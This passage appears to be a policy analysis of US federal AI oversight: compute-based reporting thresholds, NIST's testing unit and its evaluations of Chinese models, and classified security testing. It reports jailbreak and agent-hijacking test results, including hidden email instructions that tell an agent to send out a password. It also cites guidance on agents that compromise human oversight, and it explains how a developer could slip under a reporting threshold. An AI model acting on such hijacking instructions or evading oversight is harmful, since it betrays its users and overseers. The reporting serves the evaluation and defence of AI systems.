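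NIST published the final versions of both companion documents on July 26, the day they were due, but missed the deadline for its guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within NIST after the order, released only a first draft of that guidance on July 26 and a second in January 2025. The guidance was still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

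None of this guidance bound developers directly. But Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors lighter regulation of new technology, thought companies would be unwise to ignore it. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that courts could adopt NIST's testing standards as the standard of care in injury lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission could also bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to follow the guidance. Both routes are plausible, but both would be slow, and a court would need a finished standard to apply.

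### A duty to report, with no passing score

Section 4.2, the compulsory part, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies developing a potential dual-use model, or showing an intent to develop one, to report "on an ongoing basis". They had to describe their training activities and how they protected those activities from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run a copy) and how they secured the weights.

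Companies then had to report how their finished models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, along with anything they had done to improve the results or strengthen security. Until NIST issued that guidance, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

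The order did not require a model to pass any of these tests. Suppose a developer found that its model raised novices' success rate on a weapons-planning task from 20 to 45 percent. It would have to report the result and describe any measures it had taken in response. It could release the model the next day without breaking section 4.2, because the section set no maximum score and gave Commerce no power to stop a release. Officials alarmed by the result could warn other agencies, look for another law that let them intervene, or try to persuade the company to wait.

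It is less clear whether the order required companies to run the tests. Twenty state attorneys general wrote, in a letter that Chilson quoted, that it forced companies "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations". The text requires companies to provide information about test results, which could imply a duty to produce some. But the interim clause covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject. Because NIST never finished its red-teaming guidance, the interim clause applied for as long as the order was in force. In practice, the president compelled reporting more than testing.

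Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring U.S. cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could assist in cyberattacks. Biden based these rules on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### Working out 10^26 operations

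Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied the reporting duty to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A developer can estimate the total before it starts training with a common rule of thumb:

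training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of data, often a word or part of a word. As the model processes each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much calculation, or four more operations, for a total of six operations per parameter per token.

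| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| General | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| General | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Biological | 20 billion | 800 billion | 9.6 × 10^22 | No |
| Biological | 20 billion | 900 billion | 1.08 × 10^23 | Yes |

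A model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion training tokens. A developer that planned to use 17 trillion could cut its training data by 2 percent and avoid the duty, probably with little effect on the model's abilities.

The estimate works for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula should count only that fraction. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the threshold.

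The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The requirement applied to clusters whose machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second at a common level of precision, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,500 chips to reach the threshold.

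Such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days, at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs use only part of a chip's capacity, and at 40 percent the job would take 29 days. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model in about a month, even if the owner had announced no plan to do so.

### The first reports and the proposed rule

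On January 26, 2024, just before its 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The survey came from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls and studies defense industries. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had predicted that the reporting requirement would apply to companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The public never saw the answers, because the law behind the survey keeps them confidential unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense.

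BIS then tried to turn this single survey into a permanent system. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to large clusters. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

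The early notice was the most useful part of this design. A company that planned to start a large training run in September would have to tell BIS by April 15, five months ahead. But neither the order nor the proposed rule required companies to submit test results before release. If a developer finished testing in early June and released the model two weeks later, its next regular notice would not be due until July 15. BIS might have asked about the model in the spring, but the company could not have reported tests it had not yet run.

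BIS kept the general threshold for models but changed how it would measure clusters. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a building, so a company could not avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites with a fast enough link. It also excluded the speed gained from "sparsity", a technique that lets chips skip some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100 includes that gain. Without it the chip is about half as fast, so a cluster would need roughly 101,000 H100s to qualify. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

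The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or two months of one employee's time. BIS also acknowledged that the model threshold was above all or virtually all the models then in use, so the system would mainly cover the next generation.

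Critics worried more about what might happen to the information. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records a March 2024 hearing at which Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution. He thought a federal list of the country's most valuable AI computers would show foreign spies and hackers what to target. Confidentiality rules prevent officials from publishing the list but don't stop anyone from stealing it. BIS took the concern seriously enough to ask for comments on how it should collect and store the data. Collecting less would have been a fair answer, since the government could learn that a cluster existed without holding a detailed account of its defenses.

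The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and BIS never finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal that November. Trump revoked the underlying order two months later.

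### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used it to put government orders ahead of a manufacturer's other orders or to pay for new factories. Biden's order cited the act without naming a section. BIS later cited section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

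Chilson argued that this use had little to do with production, because the government was demanding confidential documents rather than buying AI or paying anyone to make more of it. The companies might have no federal contract, and he said the extra burden could discourage them from building large models. Mace and the 20 attorneys general made much the same complaint. Chilson added that the act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, since American companies already led the field. Congress was also considering dozens of AI bills, and he thought the president should not regulate before it decided.

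The claim about production is weaker than it sounds. Section 705 explicitly allows studies of industry, and a study can be useful even if it leads to no purchases. Congress has also widened the act's purposes. Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2024) listed a broader definition of "national defense" among its amendments, and the current definition includes homeland security. Six months after Chilson testified, BIS argued in its proposed rule that military equipment and cybersecurity products increasingly depend on AI, and that the government therefore needs to know which companies can supply the models and whether those models are reliable and secure.

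That explanation fits some of the questions better than others. A defense buyer needs to know if a model is unreliable or easy to sabotage. The explanation fits less well for a test of whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen. BIS answered that American industry must prepare for adversaries who use such models as weapons. That is reasonable as security policy, but it could justify questions about almost any dangerous technology.

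The emergency argument has a similar problem, because section 705 does not require a declared emergency for information requests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* called the public arguments about production and emergencies "legally dubious". It treated as more reasonable the narrower concern that an indefinite peacetime duty to report was unusual. Past surveys under section 705 captured an industry at one moment, and BIS had last studied the AI sector in 1994. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush had objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys under the section, saying they would intrude on American business owners and workers.

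The January 2024 survey therefore had a strong legal basis, since it was close to what BIS had done for decades. The quarterly system was more open to legal challenge. A court might have accepted it as a series of surveys or rejected it as a permanent regulatory program that Congress had never approved. No company sued before the order ended, so no court ruled on the question.

Chilson also warned that the order would set a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own, and events have partly supported this. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which can force companies to accept contracts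 and is far more coercive than a reporting duty. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI. But the order did not create the Title I powers, and a president could have tried to use them on an AI company without it.

A president who wanted to restore the reporting duty would also need the act to stay in force. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the act's few permanent provisions, and Section 705 is not among them. In December 2025, Congress extended the temporary provisions only to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put another extension in its text of a stopgap spending bill. That bill became law in early September and funds agencies through December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so the extension probably ends the same day. Congressional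 Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a longer renewal, to September 2031, which a House committee passed 41 to 0 in April but which had no Senate counterpart as of August.

### Whether computing power is a good measure of danger

The other main objection is to the use of computing thresholds, which Omaar (2024) opposed in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group. A threshold could cover a model that only predicts the weather because it took 10^26 operations to train, yet miss a much smaller model trained on hacking tools and stolen code that might be a serious threat. The order partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models, since the type of data matters as well as the amount of calculation.

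Progress in AI makes a fixed computing threshold less useful over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026, and a model that had it could fall well below the threshold. Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, which does not count toward the training total.

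The wording creates further gaps. BIS defined training to include later refinement, such as learning from human feedback, but its threshold applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on refining the model months later. The total exceeds the threshold, but a lawyer could argue that neither run does. The order's own phrase, "any model that was trained using" the stated amount, would have made that argument harder. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines such loopholes in more detail and recommends ways to make the thresholds more robust. It still defends them as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

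Supporters of thresholds generally accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against using it alone for high-stakes decisions. It favors using computing power as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and credits Biden's order with mainly using it this way. Tests of a model's abilities can then inform the more serious decisions.

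The main advantage of basing the requirements on computing power is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. The amount is also easier to check than a claim about a model's abilities, and a threshold based on it would exempt most of the industry. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

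A threshold that triggers only a report can be less accurate than one that triggers a ban or a long delay, because a false alarm does less harm. Under Biden's order, the developer of a harmless weather model that crossed the threshold would have had to fill in some forms. The greater weakness is that a dangerous model below the threshold would have triggered no report, and the government would have had to rely on the developer to volunteer the information. The order let Commerce lower the threshold or add other criteria, but BIS's only proposal left the general figure at 10^26.

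## The view that a standards body should test models by agreement

Biden's reporting rule required companies to send the government information about their largest models, but it never gave the government access to the models. In 2024, a small unit at NIST got that access through voluntary agreements, first with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026, five developers had agreed to let the unit test their models before release.

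Supporters of this approach argue that a company will show a technical body things it would keep from a regulator. Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its new model can write a working attack on a web browser, but the engineers aren't sure the result is real. If the agency asking about it can fine the company or delay the launch, the company's lawyers will want to say as little as the law allows. The engineers have good reason to hand over the model and ask for a second opinion if the agency can only test it. Aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licenses and removes identifying details before it shares the lessons.

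Supporters also want test methods to mature before a rule fixes them in place. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". If a statute had named the hardest tests of 2023, developers might now be required to run tests that nearly every leading model passes.

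Officials in both administrations have defended the arrangement in similar terms. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the unit under Biden, presented the first agreements as a way to advance the science of AI safety. Chris Fall, its director in May 2026, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

### One testing unit under three names

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in fall 2026 it became CAISSI. The official descriptions of its work compare as follows:

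| Task | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems | Same |
| Agreements with developers | Yes, from August 2024 | Yes | Same |
| Risks to study | Emerging risks and known impacts | National security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Same |
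| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and malign influence | Same |
| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seeking U.S. dominance of standards | Same |

Apart from the latest renaming, which changed "AI" to "SI", the mandate on the current NIST page differs from the 2025 text mainly in two places, where "NIST staff" replaces references to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

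The 2025 changes were larger. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was a strange criticism of AISI, which had no power to regulate and whose guidance for developers was voluntary and in draft. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found the statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick also promised to hold AI to national security standards.

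Testing by agreement continued, and the administration had apparently planned an even smaller change. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, an early draft of the announcement kept largely the same responsibilities, and the proposed name kept the word "safety".

The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the name. A tester can demonstrate a cyber risk by having a model break into a practice network. It is much harder to show in advance that a model will make hiring less fair or spread convincing lies during an election, so the mandate steers the Center away from such questions.

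It also leaves out the risk that an AI system will escape its operators' control, but the words "such as" make the list open-ended, and the Center has since worked on this risk. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers incidents in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. It recommends that developers monitor for such behavior, keep the evidence, shut the activity down and check that containment works before they restart the agent. It also recommends that they notify the government, but they face no penalty if they don't.

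### The testing tasks in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out the Center's first tasks, which were to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to study and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The plan recommends actions and creates no duties for companies.

| Task in the plan | Work by December 2026 |
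|---|---|
| Evaluate national security risks in frontier models | Agreements with five developers, and more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publish evaluations of Chinese models | Reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models |
| Help federal agencies run their own evaluations | Draft guidance on benchmarks, and an agreement with the government's main purchasing agency |
| Prepare for AI incidents | A workshop in May 2026, a report on it in November, and the ten practices |

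The incident work has moved slowly. More than 400 people attended the workshop, but more than 15 months after the plan came out, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed updating the agency's incident response guidelines as future work.

The plan treats American and Chinese models differently, which has affected which test results the public sees. It explicitly calls for published results on Chinese models, but for American models it calls for cooperation with the companies, which usually prefer to keep the results private.

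### The "super intelligence" order

The Center's current name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the September 29 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in agencies' official documents.

The order uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law already calls AI, while the industry usually uses the word for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in nearly every field. As Giella reported, the legal definition covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. The order's term therefore includes a simple program that scores benefit claims for fraud.

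*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, so agreements that developers signed before it can presumably keep the old term. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, it could change which systems NIST's legal duties cover. Until then, the order changes only vocabulary. California's governor responded with an order that keeps "artificial intelligence" in state documents, so a company that deals with both governments will see both terms used for the same technology.

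### How a voluntary agreement works

A developer can give the Center access to a model before release without giving it a copy. When the Center tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for comparison in 2026, it sent its questions through the cloud, and the companies kept their weights.

The Center may receive a version of a model that the public can't use. Commercial models are trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs screen what users ask and what the model answers. Developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

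The staff then run their tests, sometimes with specialists from other agencies. The May 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can use information that a company's staff may not be cleared to see. Evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the Center convenes. If evaluators find that the model can help plan an attack on a water plant, the company might add a filter, retrain the model or decide that the finding is not serious.

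NIST's announcement of the May agreements gives no confidentiality terms. Such a deal can take the form of a cooperative research agreement, and the law on those agreements bars an agency from disclosing a partner's trade secrets and lets it withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years. By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had published only a handful.

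The Center can't decide when it gets access, require a particular test, order a fix or stop the release. If it found a serious problem in the last week of May, it could warn the company and other agencies, but the company could still release the model in June.

| Partner | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Testing before and after release, and joint research |
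| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 5, 2026 | Testing before and after release, and joint research |
| General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies | Early 2026 | Evaluation when agencies buy AI through its USAi service |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit | Early 2026 | Cooperative research |

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the renegotiation aligned the 2024 agreements with the Trump administration's priorities. A new administration could therefore change what the agreements covered without asking Congress, if the companies agreed.

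### The first joint tests with the United Kingdom

AISI published its first results in late 2024 with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best earlier model solved 35 percent. The difference was only four challenges, so it was weak evidence of a real jump in ability.

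The institutes had access to both models before release but published their reports afterward. The tests could help the companies prepare, but outsiders had no chance to respond to the results before the launch.

The model evaluations that NIST has listed since then all concern Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons.

### What the Center found in Chinese models

The first of these reports came out in September 2025. The Center tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent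 of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The Center also tested agent hijacking. For example, an AI agent might read an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models.

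Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support caution about those models, but they don't show that a model is unsafe because it is foreign. Later Chinese models did better on some of the same questions. The Center's 2025 report had also found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, for similar performance. But CAISI (2026) found that by May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing that result counts in the Center's favor, since its political superiors had celebrated the opposite one.

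In between, the Center judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model up to that point.

For the DeepSeek V4 report, the Center combined results from 16 benchmarks into one score for each model with a method from educational testing. A student who passes a hard exam question has shown more ability than one who passes an easy question, so the method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

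chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The Center then converts ability to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time.

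A single score is convenient, but using one assumes that models differ on one scale from weak to strong. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking could get the same score as one with the opposite profile. Security questions often concern only one of those skills, so the Center also publishes the separate results.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models about two months old. The Center estimated that it lagged by about eight. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. The Center had committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used tasks that were not public. The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June:

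| Benchmark (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on browser software | 21.4 | Not available | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
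| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All four models are nearly tied on science and mathematics but far apart on the private programming test. One possible reason is that the Chinese models' training data contained some of the public questions. Another is that the science and mathematics tests are too easy to separate strong models. The hacking challenges are public and still show a large gap, which suggests that difficulty matters.

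The Center estimated that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a leading American model from six months earlier, and about four months behind in cyber skills. Those estimates depend on the access American developers give the Center. It tested the American models' capabilities with the screening programs switched off but the trained refusals in place, so the scores could still understate what a determined attacker would get from a stolen copy.

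The safeguard tests had mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the Center's 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved writing attacks on browser software without an openly criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, a clear improvement on DeepSeek's results a year earlier. However, Z.ai publishes the model's weights, so anyone who runs a copy can remove its refusals.

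Two weeks later the Center and the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test of another Moonshot AI model. They gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network with about 20 machines and asked it to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

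Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model can sometimes break into a small, poorly protected system on its own once someone has given it a way in, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do against a bank with a security team.

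This report was unusually well timed. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The results came out on July 23, which gave defenders a few days before anyone could download the weights.

These reports provide some evidence for the view that methods need time to mature. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the Center's own report and 24 percent in the joint report two weeks later, with no explanation of the difference. Its mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when the Center tested it without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Differences of that size matter little in a research report, but they could determine whether a company may sell its product if a law banned models above a fixed score.

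### Guidance on managing misuse

The unit runs tests and also writes guidance that developers can use on their own. AISI's main attempt at such guidance was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which set out seven objectives for developers of powerful models.

A company following the draft would start before training, by predicting how criminals or hostile states might misuse the planned model and deciding how much risk it would accept. It would protect the weights against theft, since a thief could ignore every other safeguard. After training, it would measure the danger, for example by checking whether the model helps novices plan work with a pathogen. It would release the model only once its safeguards had reduced the risk to the level it had chosen. After release, it would watch for misuse, respond to it and tell the public how it was managing the risk.

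The company chooses the acceptable level of risk, as it does under NIST's wider risk framework. The draft still made it harder to improvise, because a company that had written down its limit would have to explain to its own staff why it was later ignoring it.

Industry groups commented on the first draft of NIST's guidance in September 2024. They included SIIA, a trade association for nearly 400 information companies, which submitted *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The second draft added detail on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. NIST had apparently not finished the guidance by December 2026.

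The Center's later documents are mostly about measurement. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluation, and AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of systems already in use. The draft on uplift studies is open for comment until February 22, 2027. This focus on measurement suits a body whose mandate emphasizes demonstrable risks, but it leaves developers with more federal advice on how to measure a danger than on how to respond to it.

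### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program

A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs the AI Technology Evaluation. This July 2026 program grades models on unseen data. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes how outside groups can volunteer either test data or models.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 labeled medical images and wants to know which commercial model reads them best. If it published the images, developers could train on them and the scores would soon mean little. NIST could instead hold the images and run the models itself, so the images would be new to every model. The hospital would learn which model works best, and the developers would get a comparison that customers can trust.

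The program will have four phases. The first covers three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and accepts very few additional models or tests while NIST works out the procedures. The program measures whether models are useful and accurate, so it does not replace the Center's tests for dangerous abilities. But it addresses one of the main weaknesses of public benchmarks, and the Center could use the same approach for more of its own tests.

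### Whether companies can simply decline

A developer can refuse to take part without giving a reason. Even Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI only requests early access. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it requests a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

Supporters reply that most of the major companies have agreed to testing. In return, the companies get tests built with classified knowledge, a second opinion on alarming results, and evidence of care to show customers and courts. The agreement with the General Services Administration may add a commercial reason, because companies that want to sell to federal agencies have an interest in doing well on tests the Center helps design. American developers have also given the government versions of their models that lack some of the usual safeguards, something Biden's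 compulsory reporting rule never required.

That is good evidence that cooperation can work, but it comes from companies that expected to benefit. The incentive to cooperate is weakest when testing matters most, because a developer that is behind its rivals, short of money and worried about what testers might find has good reason to skip or delay the test. Meta was not among the five developers with agreements in May 2026.

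A company that has signed an agreement can also cooperate only in part. It could provide access three days before launch, which is enough time for automated benchmarks but not for a study with volunteers. It could leave the safeguards on, or offer an earlier version of the model. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum access period and no consequence for any of these choices.

The Center can test a model without the developer's permission once the model is on sale or its weights are public. For example, it downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers. Testing after release can still help when the developer keeps the model on its own machines, since the company can add safeguards or withdraw the service, but it may be too late if the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies.

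The claim that companies will speak freely to a body that can't punish them has also become less convincing. The Center can't punish them, but it shares its work with agencies that may be able to. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that in June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's most advanced models to citizens. Whatever the reason for that decision, company lawyers will have noticed that an agreement with NIST does not limit what the rest of the government can do.

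The Center has also moved closer to the White House. In spring 2026, Lutnick invited two senior White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described its staff as reporting there. Pilots submit reports to NASA partly because the aviation regulator has promised not to use most of those reports against them. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions no similar promise to AI developers.

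The argument that testing methods are immature is stronger, but it supports less than its defenders often want. It is a good reason to keep particular benchmarks and passing scores out of the law, but it does little to justify letting companies decide whether anyone outside may test their models at all. Congress could require developers to give the Center access a fixed number of days before release, and let the Center choose the tests and replace them as they became too easy. The Center could then improve its methods by testing every frontier model, including those whose developers would rather not take part.

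## The view that security agencies should test models under classification

Most of the Center's tests use tasks that a capable outsider could also write. This method fails for some of the most serious questions about a model, because the answers depend on information the government keeps secret. People who see frontier models mainly as a national security matter therefore want the agencies that hold those secrets to run the tests. Their view gained influence in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the lead role in judging how dangerous a model's hacking capabilities are. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

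Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a subject where testing requires classified knowledge. A university physicist could say whether a model's answer about a warhead fits known physics, but only someone who knows actual designs could say whether it would help a weapons program overcome a real obstacle. Cyber tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. An NSA analyst may already know of a flaw in widely used software that its maker hasn't fixed, and could tell quickly whether a model had found it.

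Supporters also worry about what published tests reveal. Suppose an agency posted 50 hacking tasks modeled on weak points in American water plants, along with each model's scores. A hostile government could use the tasks to choose targets and train its own model, and use the scores to decide which American model was most worth stealing.

Classification also keeps test questions out of training data, although NIST does this by keeping test data private without classifying it. Classification also means that fewer people can catch mistakes. Outsiders could spot the mismatch in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench scores only because both reports were public. If the NSA's scores for a model conflicted, only people with security clearances would find out. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on strengthening the June order, objects to relying on "institutional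 faith" where verifiable evidence should decide.

### How the 2024 memorandum divided the tests

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called NSM-25, was meant to combine the benefits of open and secret testing. It made NIST's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers and its lead for unclassified testing before release. The institute's tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and systems' ability to act on their own.

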